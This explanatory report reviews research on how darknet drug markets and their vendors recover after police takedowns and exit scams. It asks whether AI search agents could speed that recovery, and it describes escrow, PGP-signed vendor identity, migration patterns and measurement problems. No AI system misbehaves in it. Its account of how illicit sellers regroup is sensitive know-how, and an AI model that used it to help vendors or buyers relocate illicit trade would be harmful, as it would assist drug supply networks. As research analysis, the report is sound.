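# Could AI search agents speed the recovery of illicit supply networks after police takedowns?

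## What happens when a darknet market is closed, and what counts as recovery?

A darknet market is a website where many independent sellers offer mostly illegal goods, especially drugs. Users reach it through an anonymity network such as Tor, which passes traffic through several relays to hide the locations of both the visitor and the site's server. The first modern darknet market, Silk Road, opened in 2011. US police closed it in 2013, and other markets took over its trade. Police have closed many more, and the sellers and buyers have usually regrouped elsewhere. AI models can now search the web and act on what they find, so they might speed up this regrouping. Whether they could depends on which parts of it take time, which depends on what counts as recovery.

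### How a market works

The operators of a darknet market run the site and take a commission, but generally don't sell anything on it themselves. Sellers, known as vendors, post listings with a description, a price and the regions they ship to. A buyer pays in a cryptocurrency, electronic money that users can transfer without a bank, and the vendor sends the goods by ordinary post. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie point out in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* that buyers are anonymous and cannot inspect anything before they pay. Anyone who is cheated cannot go to court.

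Markets deal with this partly through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes the usual sequence. The buyer pays the market's operator, who tells the vendor that the money has arrived. The vendor then ships the goods, and the operator releases the payment once the buyer confirms delivery. The operator also settles disputes. The weakness is that the operator holds a great deal of other people's money at any given time. Some markets offered a variant in which any two of the three parties could release a payment, so that buyers and vendors could still recover the money if the operator was gone. On the large market Evolution, however, this did not work as intended and few people used it.

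The other safeguard is reputation. Buyers leave scores and comments on the vendor's page. Many markets require a score before a transaction can complete, though buyers can sometimes revise it after the package arrives, according to Haynie and Duxbury (2024) in *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets*. Cuevas and Christin, who studied eight markets between 2011 and 2023, treat scores and forum reviews as the signals that drive out dishonest vendors and flag dangerous products. Bancroft (2022), in *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion*, describes lively forum discussion of drug quality and vendors' professionalism. Some forums belong to a single market, while independent ones remain after it closes. Bracci, Nadini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19*, attribute the markets' resilience partly to these independent sites. Buyers can also use directories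 that list markets or let them look up a vendor across several markets.

When a market disappears, its ratings go offline too, but a vendor can keep a PGP key. PGP is encryption software that gives each user a public key and a private key. A vendor signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key that the vendor posted earlier. A seller who opens an account on a new market can thus prove that they are the same seller as before. The signature does not show their old ratings, which are lost unless buyers remember them or a directory has kept a copy. Not every vendor had a key. Soska and Christin found valid keys for about two thirds to three quarters of vendors on Silk Road, and for close to 90% on the two leading markets of early 2015.

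### Takedowns, exit scams and voluntary closures

In a takedown, police close the market, usually seizing servers and making arrests. In an exit scam, the market's administrators disappear with users' money, typically the funds held in escrow. Evolution's administrators took up to $12 million in bitcoins this way in March 2015, according to an estimate in *Drugs & The Internet*, a bulletin from the Australian drug research centre NDARC. In a voluntary closure, the administrators stop running the market and can give users time to withdraw their funds first.

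Darknet markets close more often through exit scams than through police takedowns. *Online Black-Markets* (Spagnoletti, Ceci and Bygstad, 2021) recorded 122 markets between October 2013 and April 2018. Exit scams ended 42 of them and police closed 9. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) counted 12 exit scams, 9 police raids and 3 voluntary closures among 24 closures, although its table lists 11, 10 and 3.

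Users can lose their escrow money in either a takedown or an exit scam, but only a takedown puts the market's records in police hands and gives vendors a reason to fear arrest. An average recovery time across all closures therefore combines cases where users are afraid of arrest with cases where they have only lost money. Users may not know at first which kind of closure has happened. When AlphaBay went offline in 2017, the police announced nothing, and many users assumed it was an exit scam (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018, *Crypto-market enforcement*).

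The takedowns that matter most for measuring recovery are these:

- **Silk Road, 2 October 2013.** US police closed the market and arrested its founder.
- **Operation Onymous, 5 November 2014.** Police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets.
- **AlphaBay, 5 July 2017.** A US-led operation closed the largest market of the time.
- **Hansa, 20 July 2017.** Dutch police closed the market after secretly running it for about four weeks, in an operation that van Wegberg and Verburgh, in *Lost in the Dream?*, describe as planned in sequence with AlphaBay's closure.
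- **Archetyp, 11–13 June 2025.** Police acting in five countries shut down a market with around 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users, by the count in Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025).

### Four things that can recover

Recovery time is the time from a closure until a stated measure returns to its earlier level. Four measures are commonly used or should be: total trade across all markets, the number of users, the return of individual vendors, and the reputation and trust those vendors had built. These can recover at very different speeds.

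An invented example shows how much measures of recovery can differ. Suppose two markets share all the trade. Market A has 1,000 vendors, 10,000 buyers and sales of $1 million a week, and Market B has half as much of each. Police close A. Twelve weeks later, 9,000 of A's buyers are shopping on B. The 500 vendors who were already on B have doubled their combined sales to $1 million a week. Eighty vendors from A, mostly large ones, have reopened on B and sell a combined $300,000 a week, and 200 new vendors sell another $200,000.

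| Measure | Before the closure | Twelve weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Total weekly trade | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Active buyers | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Active vendors, all markets | 1,500 | 780 |
| Market A's vendors still selling | 1,000 | 80 |
| Ratings on a typical returning vendor's page | 400 | 60 |

Trade has recovered completely, yet 92% of the closed market's vendors are gone. The total number of vendors can also be misleading. If 920 newcomers had arrived instead of 200, the total would be back at 1,500 with the same people missing.

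Sales on darknet markets are very unequal. Soska and Christin found that the top 1% of vendors accounted for 51.5% of all trade, while about 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods. A few hundred small vendors can therefore leave without much effect on total sales. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) found that vendor numbers rose again after Operation Onymous, although few vendors from the closed markets reappeared under recognisable names.

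### How researchers observe recovery

Most studies rely on scraping, which means running a program that copies a market's public pages. Soska and Christin scraped 35 markets a total of 1,908 times. To estimate sales, they counted each review as the sale of one unit, valued at the listing's price on the nearest date they had. They first had to clean the price data, because vendors who run out of stock sometimes set an absurdly high price instead of deleting the listing and its reviews. A leaked page later showed that one vendor had sold $3,460 worth on one day, and their estimate for that day was $3,408.

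That is a good result for one page on one market, but the losses across a whole market can be large. *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) compared scrapes of Hansa with the database that Dutch police had seized. Even a decent scraping routine missed about 46% of the items, and the revenue estimate was a quarter of the true $50 million. The missing listings also differed from the captured ones in price, popularity and type of product. Sales estimates are even less reliable where reviews are optional, so Soska and Christin made none for AlphaBay.

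The undercount is unlikely to cancel out when a study compares the weeks before and after a closure, because coverage is unlikely to stay constant. A closure sends users to the surviving markets, and scrapes of an overloaded or more guarded site may capture less during the weeks when recovery is being measured. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni had between zero and four snapshots per week. They pooled the data by week and read long-term trends because the data were too patchy for a formal test of a break in the series. Reviews also lag behind sales, since buyers tend to write them after their orders arrive.

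Blockchain data include purchases that nobody reviewed. The blockchain is Bitcoin's public ledger, which records every payment between addresses. One person can hold many addresses, so analysts group them by behaviour. For example, if a single payment draws on two addresses, the same person probably controls both. ElBahrawy and colleagues used groupings from the analytics company Chainalysis to follow 31 markets through about 133 million transactions between 2011 and 2019, which gave them a nearly continuous view of the flow of money.

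The ledger data leave out payments in other cryptocurrencies and addresses that failed the company's tests for belonging to a market. There is no outside record against which to check the address groupings as a whole. The ledger contains no product names, ratings or vendor names, so it is far better for measuring total trade and user numbers than reputation. ElBahrawy and colleagues counted users as migrants from a closed market only if they began trading on another market after the closure. This excludes careful vendors who already had accounts on both, though they are among the best placed to carry on.

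Tracing vendors means matching accounts across markets. Soska and Christin linked accounts that shared a name, a PGP key or an entry in a vendor directory, which reduced 29,258 accounts to 9,386 sellers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni searched for names that differed by only a few characters and then compared them by hand. Neither approach can find a vendor who changes both name and key out of fear of the police. That vendor looks the same in the data as one who has quit, so a measured return rate is closer to a minimum than to the true rate.

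Estimates can also overstate a takedown's effect by counting vendors who would have left anyway. Half of the sellers in Soska and Christin's data lasted 220 days or less. If vendors left at a steady rate, nearly a quarter would drop out over any twelve weeks without a takedown. A fair estimate of a takedown's effect on vendors has to subtract this turnover.

New registrations on markets and forums are the earliest signal. Hansa's rose eightfold after AlphaBay closed, according to Afilipoaie and Shortis. But accounts are free, one person can open several, and many are never used to buy or sell, so registrations show only that people are looking for somewhere to go. Forum posts are useful mainly as a record of what users believed at the time, such as the mistaken belief that AlphaBay's closure was an exit scam.

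### What an AI search agent is

An AI search agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that plans searches, opens pages, compares what it finds and acts on it over many steps. If someone wants a secondhand piano nearby, a search engine returns a list of links, and the person has to open the advertisements, discard the sold pianos and compare the rest. A chatbot without tools can explain what to look for in a used piano, but it works from text collected before some past date and has no access to this week's advertisements. An agent can run the search, read the advertisements, drop the sold pianos, search again with different words and return a short list with prices. With access to an email account, it can also write to the sellers.

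The difference between a chatbot without tools and a search agent matters after a takedown because the useful information is new, scattered and unreliable. The chatbot has no data on which market gained users last week. Ordinary search engines do not index most darknet pages, and an agent has no access to them by default either, because it can reach only the sites its tools can open.

### The question, stated precisely

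"Speeding recovery" can mean that the same vendors return sooner or that more vendors return. In the invented case, 80 of Market A's vendors had returned by week twelve. With agents, the same 80 might return by week three, or 160 might return by week twelve because some who would have given up found it easy enough to continue. Both could happen together. Either effect should be measured as uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do with the AI tool than without it. Without it, vendors and buyers would still have the forums, directories and PGP keys they already used.

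How recovery is measured limits how large an effect of AI search agents a study could find. ElBahrawy and colleagues report that total trade usually recovered within days, so agents could do little to speed that recovery. They could do more to speed the return of vendors and the rebuilding of reputations, but no published study has measured either effect. Such a study would have to count vendors repeatedly over many months to distinguish extra returns from earlier ones. If 160 vendors had returned by week twelve, for example, 80 of them might never have returned without the agents, or might have returned by week thirty anyway.

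## How quickly do trade and users return after a closure?

Total trade usually starts rising within days of a closure and returns to its earlier level within weeks, as long as a large rival market is already open. When police closed Silk Road in 2013, no rival was that large, and recovery took months. The best evidence comes from closures between 2013 and 2019. For later closures, such as Archetyp's, there are police figures and observers' accounts but no comparable sales records.

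### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Soska and Christin estimated sales for 16 of the markets they scraped and plotted the daily total as a 30-day average. Silk Road sold about $300,000 worth of goods a day in early 2013, or more than $100 million a year at that rate. At the founder's trial, the US government calculated from Bitcoin records that the market had taken in $214 million over its lifetime, which is consistent with that estimate.

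There is little data from the weeks around Silk Road's closure. The last snapshot of Silk Road dates from 18 August 2013, six weeks before police closed it. The first snapshot of Black Market Reloaded, until then a much smaller rival, dates from nine days after the closure. By that point Black Market Reloaded had taken on a large part of Silk Road's former sales. Soska and Christin believe that it and another rival, Sheep Marketplace, together replaced all of Silk Road's lost sales, but they had no usable sales data for Sheep.

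The two main successors both closed around the end of November, Sheep apparently in an exit scam. Former Silk Road administrators and vendors had meanwhile opened Silk Road 2, which grew quickly alongside several other newcomers. By late January 2014, about sixteen weeks after the takedown, total sales were far above their level before it. It is hard to call this the recovery time for one closure, because the two successors also closed during that period.

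Sales then fell again, this time without a market closing. A large theft of users' money on Silk Road 2 destroyed confidence in that market, and its sales kept falling until April, while its competitors were unaffected. The slump lasted about two months, longer than many of the interruptions that followed closures.

By autumn 2014 total trade had reached record levels. Operation Onymous then removed Silk Road 2 and several smaller markets, and buyers moved to Evolution and Agora. Within weeks, sales had recovered to more than half their previous level. Soska and Christin warned that a full assessment would need data covering a longer period. Their coverage became poor from February 2015, and they discarded the figures from then on, so their data can't show when the rest of the trade returned.

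The mix of goods took longer to settle. In normal times cannabis and MDMA each made up about a quarter of sales, and stimulants about a fifth. After the major closures and thefts, cannabis rose to as much as half, and the usual proportions returned after two to three months. Soska and Christin suggest that people who feared arrest preferred a drug that carries lighter penalties. The set of markets in the data also changed at those times, which could also explain the rise. In October 2013 the sales figures came largely from Black Market Reloaded, whose vendors may have sold more cannabis.

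### Twenty-four closures in the Bitcoin ledger

ElBahrawy and colleagues had a more continuous record, the 133 million Bitcoin transactions described earlier. They report that total trade recovered in 9 days on average after a closure, with a median of 3 days. The figures are the same in the preprint and the 2020 article. However, they use "recovered" in an unusual sense.

As ElBahrawy and colleagues explain in the preprint's appendix, they used an indicator called moving average convergence divergence, which stock traders use to spot changes in a price trend. It has three parts, and all the averages give more weight to recent weeks:

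- trend = 12-week average of weekly trade − 26-week average of weekly trade
- signal = 9-week average of the trend
- histogram = trend − signal

When trade falls, the 12-week average drops faster than the 26-week average, so the trend and the histogram turn down. ElBahrawy and colleagues treat the upturn that follows as the recovery.

An upward change doesn't mean that trade has returned to its earlier level. Suppose weekly trade has long been steady at $10 million, falls to $7.5 million after a closure and stays there. The histogram drops for four weeks and starts to rise in the fifth because its averages have begun to adjust to the lower level, although none of the lost trade has come back. This effect takes weeks to appear, so it can't explain a median of three days, and trade probably did start rising within days in most cases. But the indicator doesn't measure how close trade came to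 its old level.

The median also gives every closure equal weight, whatever the size of the market. AlphaBay had handled about $1.13 billion, counting money both in and out. Six of the 24 closed markets had handled less than $2 million each, and one of them less than $2,000. Closing a market that small has no visible effect on total trade, so the total appears to recover almost immediately. The study also counts Silk Road 2, Pandora and Blue Sky as three closures, although it dates all of them to 5 November 2014, the day of Operation Onymous. The 3-day and 9-day figures are therefore better evidence about ordinary closures than about the loss of a dominant market.

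### How many users come back

ElBahrawy and colleagues measured how many of the users who had traded in the preceding week traded again on a given day. Five days after a closure, the median of this figure across closures was 85% of its closure-day value.

The preprint made a stronger claim, that 85% of the "expected" returning users were trading on another market. The published article reports only the ratio, which is the safer reading. The ratio doesn't mean that 85% of the closed market's customers had moved within five days. The comparison group, people who traded in "the preceding week", also changes every day. Someone who stopped trading at the closure drops out of it after seven days and no longer lowers the share who trade again. The measure is useful for the first few days but would miss a permanent loss of users.

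Some of those users would have left anyway. About 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction.

People who moved to a new market had traded more than those who didn't, with median trade across everyone in the dataset of $3,883 compared with $387. Counting only trade with the closed market, the medians were $263 and $74. This helps explain how total trade can recover while many users stay away. Part of the difference may come from the method, since someone who orders every week has more chances to be detected on a new market than someone who orders twice a year.

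### Most users pick the same new market

In the first week after a closure, one market received 66.1% of all migrating users on average, with a spread of about 16 percentage points. Only 4% of migrating users moved to more than one market at once. The main destination's share of all darknet trade began to rise two days after the closure and levelled off around the sixth day at 27%, more than double its earlier share. The second most popular destination's share rose from 5% to 8.7%. These shares are rolling one-week values, which make a sudden jump look like a climb over several days, so the real shift may have been quicker than they suggest.

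ElBahrawy and colleagues compared these choices with a model in which users pick any open market with equal probability, and found a clear difference. Excluding a Russian-language market that few outsiders joined, the destination was the largest open market in 41% of closures. It was always one of the three markets that had shared the most users with the closed one.

They call this coordination, but it doesn't require users to discuss where to go. If each person separately picks the biggest market, or the one that people they know already use, most of them will end up in the same place. Forum discussion probably helps too, but the Bitcoin data can't separate its effect from that of individual choices.

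### The summer of 2017

*A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) draws on data that a team at the Oxford Internet Institute began collecting a few weeks before police closed AlphaBay on 5 July 2017. Weekly sales across the markets they observed dropped after the closure. The next week, sales more than doubled on Hansa, which police were secretly running and then closed too. Total sales returned to their earlier level in less than a month.

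AlphaBay's sales seem to fall in the two weeks before it closed, probably because Dittus estimated sales from buyer reviews, which lag behind purchases. A baseline taken from those weeks would be too low and would make the recovery look faster than it was.

The published chart covers May to July, so it includes less than four weeks after AlphaBay's closure and only about eleven days after Hansa's. It is good evidence of a quick initial rebound. By November, Dittus was describing further closures, extortion attempts, long-running attacks that flooded markets with traffic, and new doubts about whether the markets could last.

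### Why the estimates run from days to months

| Study | Closure | What counted as recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElBahrawy and colleagues | 24 closures, 2013–2019 | Upturn in the trend of total Bitcoin trade | 3 days (median), 9 days (average) |
| Dittus | AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Weekly sales back to their earlier level | Less than a month |
| Soska and Christin | Operation Onymous, 2014 | More than half of earlier daily sales | Weeks |
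| Soska and Christin | Several closures and thefts, 2013–2015 | Usual mix of goods | 2–3 months |
| Soska and Christin | Silk Road, 2013 | Daily sales above their earlier level | About 16 weeks, with two more closures in between |

Much of the range in reported recovery times comes from different definitions of recovery. After a single closure, trade can start rising in three days, reach half its old level in three weeks and return fully some time later, and any of these could correctly be reported as the recovery time. The Bitcoin data and the review data both cover Operation Onymous, and their results are compatible when "recovery" means an upturn in one and a return to a given level in the other.

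Smoothing the data adds to the differences. If all trade stopped for five days and then resumed in full, a 30-day average would fall by only a sixth. It would also take a month to fully reflect a permanent change, so averaging may account for some of the two to three months reported for the mix of goods.

Silk Road's users also had fewer alternatives when it closed than users of later markets did. Silk Road had around 1,400 vendors and its rivals had far fewer, so somebody had to build new markets before all of its users had somewhere to go. Silk Road 2 opened about five weeks later. When police closed AlphaBay, other large markets already had vendors, listings and working payment systems, so buyers could order there the same day.

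### After Archetyp

Archetyp had run since 2020 and had over 17,000 listings when police closed it in June 2025. Sarah Fares, writing for the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, followed the aftermath through public posts and other open sources.

Users had some warning of the takedown. For weeks they had seen "maintenance" messages and links that failed to load, and the moderators gave no explanation. Users argued about whether police had infiltrated the market or the administrators were preparing an exit scam. The argument ended on 16 June, when a police notice appeared on the homepage.

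Within hours of Archetyp's closure, vendors were posting on forums to reconnect with buyers and prove who they were. Archetyp had grown by taking in vendors from markets that closed earlier, and had encouraged them to announce their moves in messages signed with their PGP keys. Vendors and buyers also used encrypted messaging services to agree on where to go next, as they had after AlphaBay closed.

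Within 48 hours of the closure, scammers had launched fake versions of Archetyp, including one called "Archetyp V2". Others posed as well-known vendors and offered refunds. Many users moved to Abacus, a large rival, and the sudden traffic caused outages. Users began to distrust the site, and within weeks it vanished in what many of them took to be an exit scam.

Fares says that this recovery was faster and larger than earlier ones. The account is useful for the order of events, but it has no sales figures or measured baseline from earlier closures. Vendors who post on a forum within hours may take much longer to find customers. Trade also often started to rise again within days of earlier closures, which leaves little room for a much faster recovery.

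The size of Archetyp's trade before the closure is also uncertain. Measuring how much of it returned would require knowing that starting level. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), from the EU police agency Europol, put total turnover at €250 million or more. By August 2026, when German prosecutors had charged the alleged founder, the figure was €330 million, about a third higher, according to n-tv's *31-Jähriger soll mit Drogen-Plattform Hunderte Millionen Euro umgesetzt haben* (2026).

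Users could still face arrest after they found a new market. Between May 2025 and October 2026, police in 14 countries arrested 354 darknet vendors and buyers (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Their targets included people who had traded on Archetyp and four other markets that were already offline (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). A vendor could therefore resume trading within a week, appear in the data as a successful return, and be arrested a year later. The risk for an ordinary user still seems small. Even if everyone arrested had used Archetyp, they would make up less than one in a thousand of its users. The risk is probably higher for large vendors, whom police have more reason to pursue.

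### What a count of listings can show

Europol reports that MGM Grand, a large market with more than 15,500 listings, also shut down after Archetyp. It suggests that the administrators of Abacus and MGM Grand may have feared police attention and preferred to leave with users' money.

In July 2025 a new market opened with 41,942 listings, more than twice as many as Archetyp had. By the end of November it had 63,979, an increase of about 53%. Europol says this growth supports the idea that closures push users toward other markets.

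Listings are a poor guide to sales, though. On Evolution in 2014, Soska and Christin found that average sales per listing fell from about $85 a day in early July to about $19 in September, after new vendors and listings had arrived. If sales per listing fell by a similar proportion on the new market, total sales could have fallen even as listings rose 53%. Vendors can also post the same goods on several markets, and digital goods such as account details make it easy to fill a new site with listings. The figures show that sellers quickly offered goods on the new market, but not that buyers had returned in similar numbers.

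### Rebuilding a market in days

Users do not always have a suitable rival to move to. Crimenetwork was a German-language market for drugs, stolen data and forged documents. German police closed it in December 2024 and arrested its administrator. Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* reports that, according to the authorities, another man relaunched the market on new infrastructure a few days later. Spanish police arrested him in Mallorca in May 2026, and the second version closed too.

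According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Shut Relaunched Crimenetwork Dark Web Marketplace*, the relaunched Crimenetwork had more than 22,000 users, compared with more than 100,000 on the original, and both had over 100 vendors. The authorities estimate that the relaunched market earned more than €3.6 million in commissions and fees.

After 17 months, the relaunched version had about a fifth as many users as the original, which had been open since 2012. If both figures count everyone who ever registered, the relaunch grew faster, gaining about 15,000 users a year compared with the original's average of about 8,000, perhaps because former users knew the name. The public figures don't show how many accounts were active, so it is unclear whether total users or yearly growth is the better measure of recovery.

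Either way, the technical work took days and gathering users took much longer, so the servers were probably never the main obstacle. Language may help explain why someone rebuilt this market at all. ElBahrawy and colleagues likewise suggest that language and geography kept most migrating users away from the Russian-language market, even when it was the biggest one open.

### Faster moves to smaller markets

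Europol concludes that in 2025 users moved between markets more easily and quickly than before, and that the markets were smaller and shorter-lived. Administrators closed them sooner, before they could attract large numbers of users, and mistrust was widespread.

The evidence for faster movement is limited. Europol cites the listing figures but gives no number of days to compare with the 2013–2019 data. The finding that forums serve as meeting points after a closure is better supported, because it agrees with what Fares saw after Archetyp and with accounts of earlier closures.

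Markets were already short-lived when researchers first found that trade recovered within days, though they may well have become even shorter-lived since, as Europol says. Half of the 24 markets that closed between 2013 and 2019 had lasted less than about 14 months, going by the opening and closing dates that ElBahrawy and colleagues list. Archetyp lasted five years, longer than any of them.

People who have been through several closures can move quickly because they know what to do, keep their keys and may already have accounts elsewhere. But a market that has just received thousands of new users is a more tempting target for police and a better opportunity for an exit scam. Fast migration can therefore help cause the next closure, as may have happened with Abacus. Total trade could stay high while individual users repeatedly lose money. It could also be shrinking without the listing counts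 showing it.

### How much time faster search could save

Users found a common destination within days long before AI search agents existed, which limits how much these agents could speed up the recovery of trade. In the Bitcoin data, the main destination's share stopped growing about six days after a typical closure. A perfect tool that moved every migrating user on the first day would therefore preserve at most about six days of their trade. For a market that sold $1 million a week, that is around $860,000 per closure. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some users start buying elsewhere within two days and others only postpone their orders.

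This ceiling applies to people who would have moved anyway. If an agent brought back extra users, each would add little to total sales, because people who stay away tend to trade much less than those who move. The effect would be easier to see in user numbers than in sales.

Many of Archetyp's users also had more difficulty judging which market would last than finding one quickly. They soon reached Abacus, which then vanished, and arriving a few days earlier would have exposed more of their money. Even Abacus's administrators may not have known in June 2025 whether it would last. Users may therefore have spent some of the six days deciding whom to trust. Payment records show when users started buying again but not how long they had been searching, so these data cannot show how much of the delay better search would remove.

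## How many vendors come back, and how long does a reputation take to rebuild?

After a market closes, researchers can find very few of the vendors who sold only there. About 8% turned up on the main surviving markets within twelve weeks of Operation Onymous, and about 10% moved to the main surviving market after Evolution's exit scam. Vendors who already had a shop on a surviving market mostly kept selling. Highly rated vendors who had to open a new account needed about three months to regain their scores and prices.

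### Vendors after Operation Onymous

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied five of the largest markets, using copies of the sites that an independent researcher, Gwern Branwen, had made between January 2014 and March 2015. Operation Onymous closed three of the markets (Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra), while Agora and Evolution stayed open. The data cover 7,280 different vendors.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted a vendor as active in any week when at least one buyer left a review. They sorted the vendors who had been active in the five weeks before the takedown by where they had sold, then looked for the same or very similar names on Agora and Evolution.

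| Where the vendor had sold before | Selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

The study gives only percentages, not the number of vendors in each group, so it is hard to say how precise they are. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni consider the rise from 6% to 8% too small to interpret. The figures also seem to be cumulative. If so, a vendor who made one sale in week three and then quit still counts as selling in week twelve.

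Vendors who had sold only on Agora and Evolution lost no accounts, so they serve as a comparison group. In the first four weeks, 25% of them had no recorded sale, whereas only about 8% would have left at the turnover rate that Soska and Christin measured. Others may have paused out of caution, and Branwen's incomplete copies probably missed some. By week twelve, the missing share had fallen from 25% to 19%. Among vendors from the closed markets, it had fallen only from 94% to 92%. Few of those vendors can therefore have been waiting just a month or two for things to calm down.

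Of the vendors who had sold on both seized and surviving markets, 89% carried on, although they had much the same reason to fear arrest as those who had sold only on seized markets. Fear of what police had found therefore can't fully explain why vendors in the second group disappeared. Already having a shop open elsewhere, with ratings on it, may have helped the first group continue. Vendors who had opened several shops may also have been more committed from the start.

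If the open shop was what mattered, an AI search agent that made it easier to get established on a new market might increase the number of returning vendors, but it would do little if the reason was commitment. The study doesn't report how large or experienced the vendors in each group were, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The total number of active vendors recovered far better than the individual vendors did. It fell until December, but by March 2015 it had almost returned to its October peak, even though two markets were open instead of five. (Elsewhere the article says the recovery took about a month, which is hard to reconcile with its weekly counts.) Sellers who were new, or appeared to be, must have replaced most of those who had left.

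### How most users can return when most vendors do not

These results seem to conflict with ElBahrawy and colleagues' finding that, five days after a closure, recent users were trading again at 85% of the closure-day rate. But the two studies counted different people, and most users are buyers. Archetyp, for example, had nearly 200 registered users for every vendor.

The percentages also have different bases. The 85% comes from comparing activity on two days less than a week apart, while the 8% comes from tracking a fixed group of vendors for twelve weeks. Bitcoin records can also link a buyer's payments after a change of name, which a search for vendors' names can't do.

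An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a market has 10,000 buyers, 500 vendors and sales of $500,000 a week. Four hundred of the vendors sell only there and account for $200,000 of those sales. The other hundred also have shops on a rival market and account for the remaining $300,000. Police close the market, and vendors return at the rates seen after Operation Onymous. In each group, the vendors who return had average sales for that group.

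| Vendors | Before the closure | Selling on the rival after 12 weeks | What those vendors used to sell here each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the closed market | 400 | 32 (8%) | $16,000 |
| On both markets | 100 | 89 (89%) | $267,000 |
| All | 500 | 121 (24%) | $283,000 |

On the day of the closure, 20% of the people who had traded in the previous week trade again. Five days later, 17% do, which is 85% of the earlier rate. Vendors make up less than 5% of all users, so this figure would barely change even if all of them had vanished. The 121 vendors still selling used to make 57% of the closed market's sales. The rival's other vendors and some newcomers can supply the remaining buyers.

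Return rates based on names could be much too low because they miss vendors who reopen under new names. If half of the 368 missing single-market vendors had done so, the true return rate in that group would be 54% rather than the 8% measured by name.

There is some direct evidence that other vendors take over the trade of one who disappears. Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* followed MDMA sellers on Agora after Dutch police arrested one of the biggest in December 2014. The arrested vendor had been making about $11,800 a week there. Eighteen other Dutch vendors who were active before and after the arrest increased their combined weekly revenue from about $33,200 to $40,200, a gain equal to roughly 60% of the lost sales, although eight of them lost revenue. Police kept the arrest quiet until March, so buyers and sellers were reacting to the vendor's absence rather than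 to news of the arrest. However, trade across the rest of Agora also rose after Christmas, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the arrest.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also argue that buyers turned to fewer, more trusted vendors after Operation Onymous, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured the average vendor's share of a market's reviews, which is always one divided by the number of vendors. With 1,000 vendors it is 0.1%, whether buyers spread their orders evenly or all choose the same ten vendors. The measure therefore rises whenever vendors leave, even if buyers haven't changed their habits.

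### What a missing vendor may have done

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni list several things that could have happened to the vendors they couldn't find. Better search would help in only some of these cases.

| What the vendor did | How it looks in the data | What better search could change |
|---|---|---|
| Quit selling | Missing | Little, unless the vendor quit because no suitable market turned up |
| Reopened under a new name | Missing, plus one apparent newcomer | It can't bring back someone who has already returned |
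| Moved to a market outside the data | Missing | Little, because the vendor has already found a market |
| Moved to selling offline | Missing | Perhaps something, if selling online became easier again |
| Waited more than twelve weeks | Missing | It could shorten the wait if the vendor was unsure which market to trust |

Most of the vendors who went missing after Operation Onymous probably didn't quickly return under new names, at least on Agora and Evolution, the two markets in the study. If they had, new registrations there should have jumped. Instead, registrations fell and didn't pick up until January 2015. This isn't conclusive, because the takedown may also have scared off genuine newcomers, which could have hidden a rise in renamed vendors.

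Some vendors may have moved to smaller markets. By Ladegaard's count, the number of open markets fell from 19 to 12 after the operation and took a little over six months to recover. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni covered only two of the surviving markets, though these were among the largest. Nobody has comparable data on how many vendors moved offline.

Evolution's disappearance in March 2015 is a useful comparison because police played no part in it. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, matched PGP keys and account names to trace sellers from Evolution to Agora, by then the only large market left. About 10% of Evolution's sellers moved there.

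That is close to the 8% after Operation Onymous, even though Evolution's sellers had no new reason to fear arrest. This suggests many vendors don't come back even without police pressure. Some of Evolution's sellers had lost money in the exit scam, and many were probably small sellers who would soon have left anyway. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though. The exit scam data cover about sixteen weeks after the closure and would again miss sellers who moved to smaller markets.

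Finding the new market can't have been the main obstacle for the other 90% of vendors, because Agora had been one of the two leading markets for months and was the obvious place to go. A search agent would have been little help to them in finding where to reopen. It might have helped a vendor who wanted to continue but had lost touch with customers, but no study has counted how many of the missing vendors were in that position.

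Ladegaard followed individual sellers after police closed Silk Road and Silk Road 2, and found that many moved to other markets and continued to earn large sums there. This suggests vendors are better able to relocate, but it is compatible with a return rate of 8% among single-market vendors if the sellers who relocated were mainly large ones or already had shops elsewhere. Even a few hundred successful sellers could be a small share of everyone who had an account.

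### Vendors who use several markets

A second shop seems to matter a great deal after a closure, but most vendors in 2014 and 2015 didn't have one. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified 2,344 sellers behind the 3,005 accounts on Agora and Evolution, and 73% used only one account.

*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, a more recent study by Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, looks at how vendors spread across markets. It followed 17 English-language markets for about twelve weeks, from November 2020 to February 2021. The vendors sold stolen data, such as card details, and forged documents rather than drugs. In January, partway through the study, police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest markets at the time.

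Ouellet and colleagues drew a link from one market to another whenever a vendor who had listed goods on the first began listing on the second. In the month before police seized one of the markets, there were 95 links out of a possible 272. The markets were more closely connected in the month after the seizure, with 122 links.

The links don't give a return rate, because a vendor who lost a shop on DarkMarket and opened another elsewhere creates the same kind of link as a vendor who kept an old shop and added a new one. The researchers also had incomplete data on DarkMarket for the three weeks before it closed, and they matched only vendors whose names were identical.

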